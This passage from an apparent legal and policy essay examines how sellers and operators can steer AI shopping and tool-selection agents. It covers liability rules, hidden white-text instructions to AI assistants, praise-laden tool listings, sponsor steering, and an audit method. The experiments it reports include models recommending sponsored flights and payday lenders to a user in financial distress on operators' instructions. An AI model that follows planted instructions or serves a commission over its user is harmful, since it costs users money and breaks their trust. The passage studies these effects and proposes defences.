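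The other premises give the seller's argument much less support. A doctor has a professional duty to discuss serious risks, and a patient can sue for malpractice if the doctor neglects it. An agent operator's duties depend largely on its own terms of service, and it is unsettled whether the operator owes its users loyalty. Doctors also need a licence, which a medical board can take away, so a drug company can assume some minimum competence. Anyone can release a shopping agent, though, and a seller may not know which agent is reading the listing.

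Doctors usually carry malpractice insurance as well. A large operator can pay claims without it, but the user would first have to show that the operator owed them a duty. In medicine, the doctrine shifts responsibility to a doctor whom the patient can sue. If it shielded a seller who misled a shopping agent, and the operator owed the user nothing, the user would bear the whole loss.

A seller might do better with a related rule for ordinary products. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can warn a knowledgeable buyer and leave that buyer to warn others, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to do so. Relying on an AI agent may not be reasonable, because models sometimes leave out important facts, as they did with prices in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment. The seller's argument would be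 stronger if operators guaranteed that certain warnings would reach the user.

### Deception law and its human reader

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group in light of that group's knowledge. One of the FTC's examples is a drug advertisement aimed at doctors.

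A false suitcase measurement easily meets this test if the agent repeats it to the user, even though the claim arrived through an intermediary. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer labelled underwear as wool when some of it was only 10% wool. The retailers knew what the labels meant, but their customers didn't, and the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the manufacturer.

The case is harder when an agent buys without showing the claim to anyone. The FTC could argue that the user reads the claim through the agent, so misleading the agent misleads the user. That interpretation is sensible, but the policy refers to consumers, and the groups in its examples are made up of people. A "reasonable agent" test would also have to specify which agent, because models respond so differently to the same claim.

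Deception law also allows *puffery*, vague praise that no reasonable person would take literally. The phrase "travellers' favourite" might qualify. Courts tolerate puffery because they assume people discount it, but a model may not discount it enough.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims that would lead the average consumer to make a different purchasing decision. The Court of Justice describes this consumer as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. It has accepted that human cognitive biases can affect such a person, but it was not discussing the biases of AI agents. Busch (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that EU consumer law as a whole assumes a person makes the purchase.

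Private lawsuits for misrepresentation are more adaptable. If a seller lies to a company's human buyer and the buyer places an order because of the lie, the company can sue. A court could treat an AI purchasing agent like that buyer, or as a tool through which the user received the seller's statement.

One obstacle to liability is that deception traditionally requires someone to believe something. In 1903 an English judge defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe" that something false is true, and it is at least debatable whether software believes anything. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 avoids the problem in criminal cases by saying that a person can make a false representation to a machine, even if no human is involved. Legislators could add the same rule to consumer law.

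### Text that only the machine reads

A seller can also influence an agent without making a false statement. For example, a seller can use white text on a white background to instruct AI assistants to choose suitcase B. The instruction is neither true nor false, and the user never sees it. Busch describes a similar technique in which a seller changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change what the agent identifies.

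Laws against misleading consumers cover these methods poorly. In July 2026, Busch found no EU provision that protects AI agents from manipulation, although detailed rules protect people from manipulative web pages. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation of lawyers and scholars, has drafted a model rule that legislators could adopt. It would forbid a business to run its online interface in a way that is likely to seriously impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job. Because the rule is based on the effect on the assistant's performance, it avoids disputes about what the assistant believed.

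The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, could help. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. This wording might cover a hidden instruction that changes what a consumer buys, though it refers to consumers rather than their AI agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects that still need careful study.

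Hidden text is good evidence of the seller's intent. A seller can explain a wrong measurement as a typing error, but will struggle to explain why an instruction to AI assistants was invisible to people.

### Whose purchase is it?

In the United States, a user usually won't be able to escape a bad purchase by arguing that the agent made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, recognises contracts between "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed their actions. Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* gives Ohio's version. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 suitcases instead of 10 on a site that gives no chance to correct the order. It has no similar provision for mistakes made by the buyer's own agent.

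The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, takes a similar approach. The General Assembly endorsed it in December 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change this.

Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller who planted a hidden instruction would know that the user did not expect the result. But the model law mainly concerns contracts between businesses, and it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it.

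The European Law Institute would give consumers more protection. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* explains that under Article 22 of the institute's model rules, an assistant's action may not count as the consumer's if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at the event, worried that this would be unfair to traders. Her concern is reasonable when the trader is honest, since a shop can't know that a customer's agent has malfunctioned, but not when the seller's own false listing caused the mistake.

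American law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but CBA, a trade association for American banks, says it is uncertain how these protections apply to agents. If the user gave the agent access to an account, the bank can argue that the user authorised the payment, even if the agent chose the wrong product.

### What the newest rules do for the buyer

Several recent rules stop companies from blaming their software, but this doesn't guarantee compensation.

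Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. The law doesn't create any new duty, so an operator that had no duty to check a suitcase's measurements before AB 316 still has none.

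The revised EU Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. A person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but only for harm such as injury, damage to other property or loss of data. The directive could cover a fire caused by a faulty suitcase battery, but not a suitcase that is merely too big or too expensive.

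Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on March 9, 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is.

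The guidance mostly concerns agents that businesses use to deal with their customers. It clearly matters to a seller whose AI model writes false listings, as Gemini did in the *Toolflation* experiment. It is less helpful in the case of an honest operator whose agent relied on such a listing.

The Digital Fairness Act would regulate purchasing agents more directly. Under Article 26, a user would choose at the start whether to confirm all purchases, some or none. If the operator is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation whatever the user chose, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). This rule would give users a chance to catch purchases influenced by a commission, but it wouldn't require confirmation when there is no conflict and a seller has lied to the agent.

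As of early December 2026, the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

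### One false listing and three possible defendants

Suppose a user asks an agent for a cabin suitcase under $150 that fits an airline's limit of 55 × 40 × 20 cm, and lets the agent buy it without further approval. Suitcase A fits and costs $100. Suitcase B is 25 cm deep, but its seller claims it is 20 cm deep and sturdier than A. The agent buys B for $120. At the airport, the user has to pay $60 to put it in the hold. If B were described accurately, it would sell for $70.

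If the user keeps the suitcase, the loss is:

$120 − $70 + $60 = $110

If the user returns it for a refund, only the $60 airport fee remains.

| Defendant | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The suitcase doesn't match its description | Finding the seller and suing over $110 |
| Platform | It made a false claim itself or ignored a known problem | Legal protection for hosting other people's listings |
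| Operator | It broke a promise or failed to take reasonable care | Terms of service and limits on claims for purely financial loss |

The user's strongest claim is against the **seller**. In American contract law, a description that forms part of the bargain is a warranty, and the user doesn't need to prove that the seller knew it was false. British and EU law also require goods to match their description. In many cases the user should be able to recover the airport fee, since anyone selling a cabin suitcase can foresee it.

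Fraud is harder to prove because the seller must have known that the measurement was false or not cared whether it was true. If an AI model invented the measurement, the seller may say that nobody noticed the error, though the buyer would still have a contract claim. A victim's carelessness is ordinarily no defence to fraud, so it ordinarily would not help the seller to argue that the agent should have found reviews complaining about the size. That argument could matter in a negligence case.

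The practical problems are bigger. The seller may be abroad, have closed its account, or have corrected the listing since the sale. The user needs a record of what the agent read, which probably only the operator has. Instead of suing, the user can ask the card company to reverse the payment because the product wasn't as described, which will often be easier. In Britain, a credit card company can also be liable for a seller's misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100.

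The **platform** that hosted the listing has more protection. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents users from suing a website as the publisher of someone else's content. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts that don't know about illegal content, but a marketplace can lose this protection in consumer cases if it makes shoppers think it is the seller. The user has a stronger case if the platform sold the suitcase itself or gave it a badge with a false claim such as "fits all airlines", because the platform would then be answering for its own statement.

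A claim against the **operator** depends on what the operator promised and what its agent did. The operator's terms probably warn that product information may be wrong. Many American courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship. AB 316 would stop a Californian operator from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the operator could still argue that a careful human shopper would have believed the listing too.

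Air Canada lost a somewhat similar case in 2024. Its chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. But Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own fares, while the suitcase agent repeated a false measurement from an outside seller.

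The user would have a better case if the agent had ignored obvious warning signs, such as ten reviews reporting that B didn't fit the airline's limit. It would also be stronger if the agent had broken a clear instruction by spending $160, or if the seller had secretly paid the operator a commission.

With only $110 at stake, few people would sue any of the three. If B's seller deceived 10,000 users in the same way, the total loss would be $1.1 million, enough to interest a regulator or a lawyer bringing a group claim. The operator is best placed to notice the pattern because it has records of what its agents read and bought. It could refund the users and then seek the whole amount from the seller, but existing law gives it little reason to do so.

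## Independent information and the design of what the agent reads

Liability rules apply after a seller has misled an intermediary. It may be cheaper to prevent a bad choice, either by giving the intermediary independent information or by changing what it reads. Researchers have been testing how independent information affects doctors for more than forty years.

### Sending independent educators to doctors

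In *academic detailing*, an educator with nothing to sell visits doctors in their offices, as a drug representative would, and argues for better prescribing. Avorn and Soumerai tested this in a randomised trial in four American states (*Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, 1983). Pharmacists made two short visits to doctors who often prescribed propoxyphene, cerebral vasodilators or the antibiotic cephalexin, and 92% of the doctors assigned a visit agreed to it. Inappropriate prescribing of these drugs fell by 14% compared with a control group.

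The method borrows heavily from drug companies. Soumerai and Avorn (1990), in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, advise educators to find out why a doctor prescribes a drug before arguing against it. More evidence about aspirin won't help a doctor who prescribes painkillers because patients demand them, so the educators also brought leaflets for patients and advice on handling their requests. They raised the arguments against their own recommendations too, because a doctor who already knows those arguments will distrust someone who leaves them out.

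Later trials mostly found small improvements. *Educational outreach visits* (2007), a review by the research network Cochrane, covers 69 trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. In 17 comparisons of prescribing, the median improvement was 4.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 points.

Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, reviewed 118 newer studies and found a median improvement of 4.0 points in the 36 most reliable ones. The results varied more than before. Although Avorn co-wrote the review, it reports that 11 of the 36 studies found no significant change in any prescribing outcome. Visits worked more often when the educator met doctors individually, or when the programme added something else, such as data on the doctor's own prescribing.

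These effects look larger than the 1.67-percentage-point fall in promoted drugs' share at hospitals that restricted sales representatives. But the comparison favours the educators because they choose problems where doctors have a lot of room to improve.

Soumerai and Avorn estimate that a full-scale programme would save two to three times what it costs, not counting any benefit to patients' health. *Cost-effectiveness and Economic Benefit of Continuous Professional Development for Drug Prescribing* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 studies of prescriber training in general and found median drug savings of $79,373 compared with no training. *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals* points out that the cost per patient is lower when the doctor treats more patients or the change lasts longer. By that reasoning, independent information should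 be very cheap to deliver to AI agents, because one set of test results can reach every copy of an agent.

Someone still has to pay for the tests. In *"Unsales" Pitches*, Avorn told Harvard Magazine that government agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and Canada had adopted academic detailing, but it spread more slowly in the United States because "no one is in charge". The US Department of Veterans Affairs now runs a large national programme. It pays for its patients' drugs, so it benefits directly from better prescribing.

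One trial in Rome and colleagues' review suggests that teaching doctors may not always be necessary, and that what they see while prescribing may matter as much as what they have learned. Fourteen American medical practices tried to reduce prescriptions of heavily marketed sleeping pills. In practices where doctors attended a 45-minute session and saw computer alerts when prescribing, the pills' share of prescriptions was about a quarter lower than in practices with neither. Practices with only the alerts did about as well.

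### Narrowing the choice before anyone reads a sales pitch

Hospitals and insurers also use *formularies*, lists of approved drugs. A committee compares the drugs in advance, and a doctor who wants an unlisted one usually has to justify the exception. A sales representative can still praise an unlisted drug, but the doctor can't easily prescribe it.

The evidence for such restrictions is weaker than the evidence for educational visits. In their 1984 review of hospital prescribing, Soumerai and Avorn found that improving doctors' knowledge alone did little, and that the other suggested remedies lacked well-controlled studies. In 1990 they warned that restrictions can harm the quality of care at least as much as they reduce spending. A formulary also gives drug companies a reason to try to persuade the committee instead of the doctor.

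An AI agent could use something similar. An ordinary program could discard every suitcase that costs over $150 or exceeds the airline's size limit before the model reads any descriptions. Sales language could then influence only the choice among suitcases that meet the request. This protects users only if the filtering rules come from their own requirements. An operator's list of partner shops also narrows the choice in advance, but the operator may have chosen those shops because they pay commissions.

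### Praise against facts in tool listings

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested how the content and format of tool listings affect an AI agent's choice of tool. These tools include programs that send email or fetch weather forecasts. Agents often find them in registries, which are public directories where each tool's provider writes its own description.

In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. Both descriptions gave the same account of what the tool does, and Wang could add praise or a checkable specification, such as a weather forecast's resolution, to one of them. Neutral filler kept the lengths similar. Wang ran every trial in both orders so that a preference for the first listing wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of praise. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and Wang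 fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

The praise contained no usable information. It consisted of claims that a tool was "world-class" or popular, that experts vouched for it, or that users would be delighted. Using all four kinds together raised the share of trials in which the model chose the tool from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A single superlative raised the share by 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, about as much as a checkable specification did. With either model, a provider therefore has little reason to publish facts instead of praise.

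When two listings were identical, each model chose the first about 86% of the time and the second about 14%. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time.

Wang also tested praise for tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool covered the wrong country or language, neither small model ever chose it, however much it was praised. The models were less reliable when a tool's numeric limit was too low for the task. In those cases, praise raised the rate at which nano chose the tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%.

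The worst results came from a request involving a 300 MB file, where one tool could handle 5 MB and the other 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. When the task was to email 120 people and the weaker tool allowed only three recipients, praise misled nano in 20% of trials. Mixing megabytes and gigabytes may have made the file sizes harder to compare, though Wang tested too few tasks to be sure. A suitcase listing in inches could cause similar trouble when the airline's size limit is in centimetres.

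### What structured fields change

In a further experiment, Wang showed the models the same numeric limits in different formats. Some versions put the limit in a *structured field*, a labelled entry for one fact, such as "maximum recipients: 500". The prose versions put it in a sentence in the description. The praise was always for the tool that couldn't do the job.

| What the agent read | Nano chose the capable tool | Mini chose the capable tool |
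|---|---|---|
| Prose without praise | 84% | 100% |
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Structured fields with praise | 75% | 87% |
| Structured fields only | 88% | 100% |

The top row comes from the praise experiment, in which mini was tested on only two of the four kinds of task. Even so, the table shows that fields weren't much better than plain prose. They helped nano mainly by weakening the praise. Adding sales text to the fields removed about a third of nano's improvement and all of mini's, so the format isn't reliable while the praise remains.

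Wang draws three recommendations for registries from these results:

- State each tool's capabilities and limits in fields that the registry controls.
- Hide providers' sales text from the agent while it chooses. People can still read it afterwards.
- Randomise or rotate the order of the listings.

Randomising the order of the options stops the same provider from always benefiting from the agent's position bias, and so leaves less reason to pay for the top position, but it doesn't make any single choice better. Data fields can reduce the bias, but only when they contain enough facts to decide between the options. In ACES, position still affected the agents' choices when they read a plain data list, perhaps because the request was vague and several options were reasonable.

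Nobody has tested the three measures together in a working registry. The main experiments offered only two tools at a time. In an exploratory test with five tools, three of the four models always chose the one with sales language, so longer lists don't seem to solve the problem.

Providers are unlikely to give up sales language on their own. Suppose nano chooses between two equally good tools, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by 23, as Wang estimates. If both providers use praise, each gets half the choices. If one stops, its share falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 23), or about 4%, so neither is likely to stop alone, even though both would save effort if they stopped together. If the registry removes the praise before the agent reads the listings, neither provider has a reason to write it.

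### Asking for a table

A shopper can change the request, but can't redesign a registry. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight experiment with ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The operator again suggested favouring sponsors, whose flight cost about twice as much. The researchers added one of four short requests to the user's message.

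| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

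The table helped less than the paper's title suggests. The request that included the table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without the table. Because the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, any model that followed the rule had to reject it. A traveller who cares about legroom as well as price can't use such a simple rule. The request to disregard sponsorship is more useful to that traveller because it worked without naming a criterion for choosing a flight.

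All four requests are easy to write, but users have to know they might need them. Operators could add them by default, though an operator that earns commissions has little reason to. When the researchers instead told GPT-4o in its standing instructions to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%, a much smaller improvement than the users' requests produced.

Telling a model to ignore sponsors worked far better than telling ACES agents to ignore position, possibly because sponsorship reached the model as an instruction, which the user's message could contradict. A shop page doesn't instruct an agent to prefer the top row. In Wang's exploratory tests, a warning that some tools were commercial partners also did little. It gave the models a reason to be suspicious but didn't tell them how to choose, and it changed the choices of only one model in five.

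The defence against sponsors could also weaken if an operator told the model to keep favouring them even when users object, because some developers train models to give an operator's instructions priority over a user's. Wu and colleagues' operator only suggested favouring the sponsors, and Maier and colleagues didn't test the stricter instruction.

### How a repeated experiment can go wrong

Maier and colleagues first tried to reproduce the flight experiment from the written description alone, and got the wrong results. They used a second AI model to record which flight each answer recommended. This grader had too little room to finish its reasoning and often returned nothing, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. Some models' answers arrived in an unexpected part of the output, so the program saved blanks. The grader also read the models' private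 reasoning and counted the sponsorship as disclosed when the word "sponsor" appeared there, although the user would never have seen it.

With these errors fixed, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight 61% of the time, compared with about 70% in the original study. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, down from about 71%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had changed GPT-4o in the meantime without changing its name. As in the original study, models favoured sponsors more for richer users and hardly responded to the commission rate.

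The measured sponsored rate also depended on the grader. Three graders read the same 1,000 answers and put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. An auditor should avoid graders where possible and record something unambiguous, such as which product the agent put in the cart.

### A routine for measuring steering

These experiments suggest a test that an operator or an outside auditor could repeat. For a sales phrase in a suitcase listing, it would go like this:

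1. Write one realistic request and choose at least ten pairs of similar suitcases. Keep their prices, ratings and specifications the same throughout.
2. Add the phrase to one suitcase in each pair, and a neutral sentence of the same length to the other. Otherwise the agent may simply prefer the longer description.
3. Run each pair in four layouts, with the phrase on either suitcase and that suitcase in either position.
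4. Use the settings that customers get, and repeat each layout many times, since the same agent can choose differently from one run to the next.
5. Calculate the steering from the shares choosing the suitcase with and without the phrase.
6. Save the model version, the date and every result, and run the same test after each model update.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent chooses the suitcase with the phrase this often:

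| Position | Phrase on suitcase A | Phrase on suitcase B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 92% | 88% |
| Listed second | 44% | 36% |

The average is 65%. If the agent must choose one of the two, the average without the phrase is 50%, because each suitcase is the target equally often. So the phrase steers 15% of choices. An auditor who always listed the target first would see it win 90% of the time and might blame the phrase for what was mostly position bias.

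With 1,600 independent runs, the margin of error on that average is about 2.5 points. But runs with the same pair of products aren't fully independent, so adding pairs helps more than repeating one. Buecheler and colleagues used six pairs per product category and warn that this can make the margin look too small.

The auditor should also check that the test works. Two neutral sentences should produce no steering, and a blunt demand to choose one product should produce a lot, at least in a model known to be vulnerable. To find a phrase's price-equivalent, the auditor can repeat the test while raising the promoted product's price until the increase cancels the phrase's effect.

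Some pairs should have a clearly better product, because steering an agent between equally good suitcases does less harm than steering it to a worse one. *CAVEAT* does this with a whole shop. It keeps the catalogue, prices and best product the same in every condition, so a worse purchase must come from the way the shop presents them or from chance.

### Who could run the test

Anyone who can pay for a model through a programming interface, including universities, consumer groups and sellers, can measure how it responds to listings. But *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing recommendations, warns that such tests leave out the rest of the finished product.

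To test a finished agent, an outside auditor needs ordinary user accounts and a shop whose pages the auditor controls. The auditor can then send the agent to two versions of a listing and compare the purchases. The results reflect the effect of the operator's instructions, even though the auditor doesn't see them. The operator could recognise the test shop and make its agent behave better there, so auditors would need to change shops and products from time to time.

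Testing the effect of a commission requires more access, because someone has to switch off the operator's commercial instructions and ranking rules for half the runs. A regulator could order the operator to do this, and could choose the requests and products itself so that the operator can't prepare for them. The regulator would also need the exact model version that customers used.

### What remains exposed

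If agents read only fields, sellers will concentrate on those fields. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes a system that helps retailers win more AI recommendations. Its advice can include completing the structured data for a shop's top 50 products, adding a feature to product titles and changing prices. Much of this would also help shoppers. Nobody has yet shown that it increases recommendations for real shops, and the paper proposes a four-week trial with a comparison group to test this.

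A seller can also enter false information in a field. The suitcase that was really 25 cm deep would pass every check if its seller entered 20. Wang notes that registries would have to verify the fields, but didn't test ways of doing so. A registry can check a software tool by running it, but somebody has to measure a suitcase. A shop with millions of products will probably check only a sample or wait for complaints.

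Whoever chooses the fields also has some power over the result. If a shop provides a field for weight but none for wheel quality, the agent will tend to favour light suitcases. Hiding all the prose would make this worse, because useful facts that fit no field would be hidden along with the praise. A registry could let sellers propose new fields, as long as the registry decides which to add.

Better product comparisons won't prevent some harms. When Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o recommended them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. The ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A neutral table of payday loans might show which one is cheapest, but it wouldn't include advice to avoid them all. A rule that excludes such loans before they reach the model would protect this user better.

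The biggest obstacle to randomising the order of listings is lost advertising income. A registry that earns nothing from placement can randomise at little cost, and may attract more users if their agents choose better tools. Much of Amazon's advertising income comes from positions that randomisation would make worthless, so Amazon seems very unlikely to adopt it voluntarily. A shop with thousands of suitcases would also need to filter them by the user's requirements before shuffling, so that the agent doesn't have to read pages of irrelevant ones.

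An operator could do much of this without the shop's help. Its software could collect the search results, remove the sales text, put the facts into fields and shuffle the list before the model sees it. The shop would still control which products appear in the results, and it could block the agent, as Amazon did with Muse. An operator negotiating for access might then have to promise to keep the sponsored products at the top.
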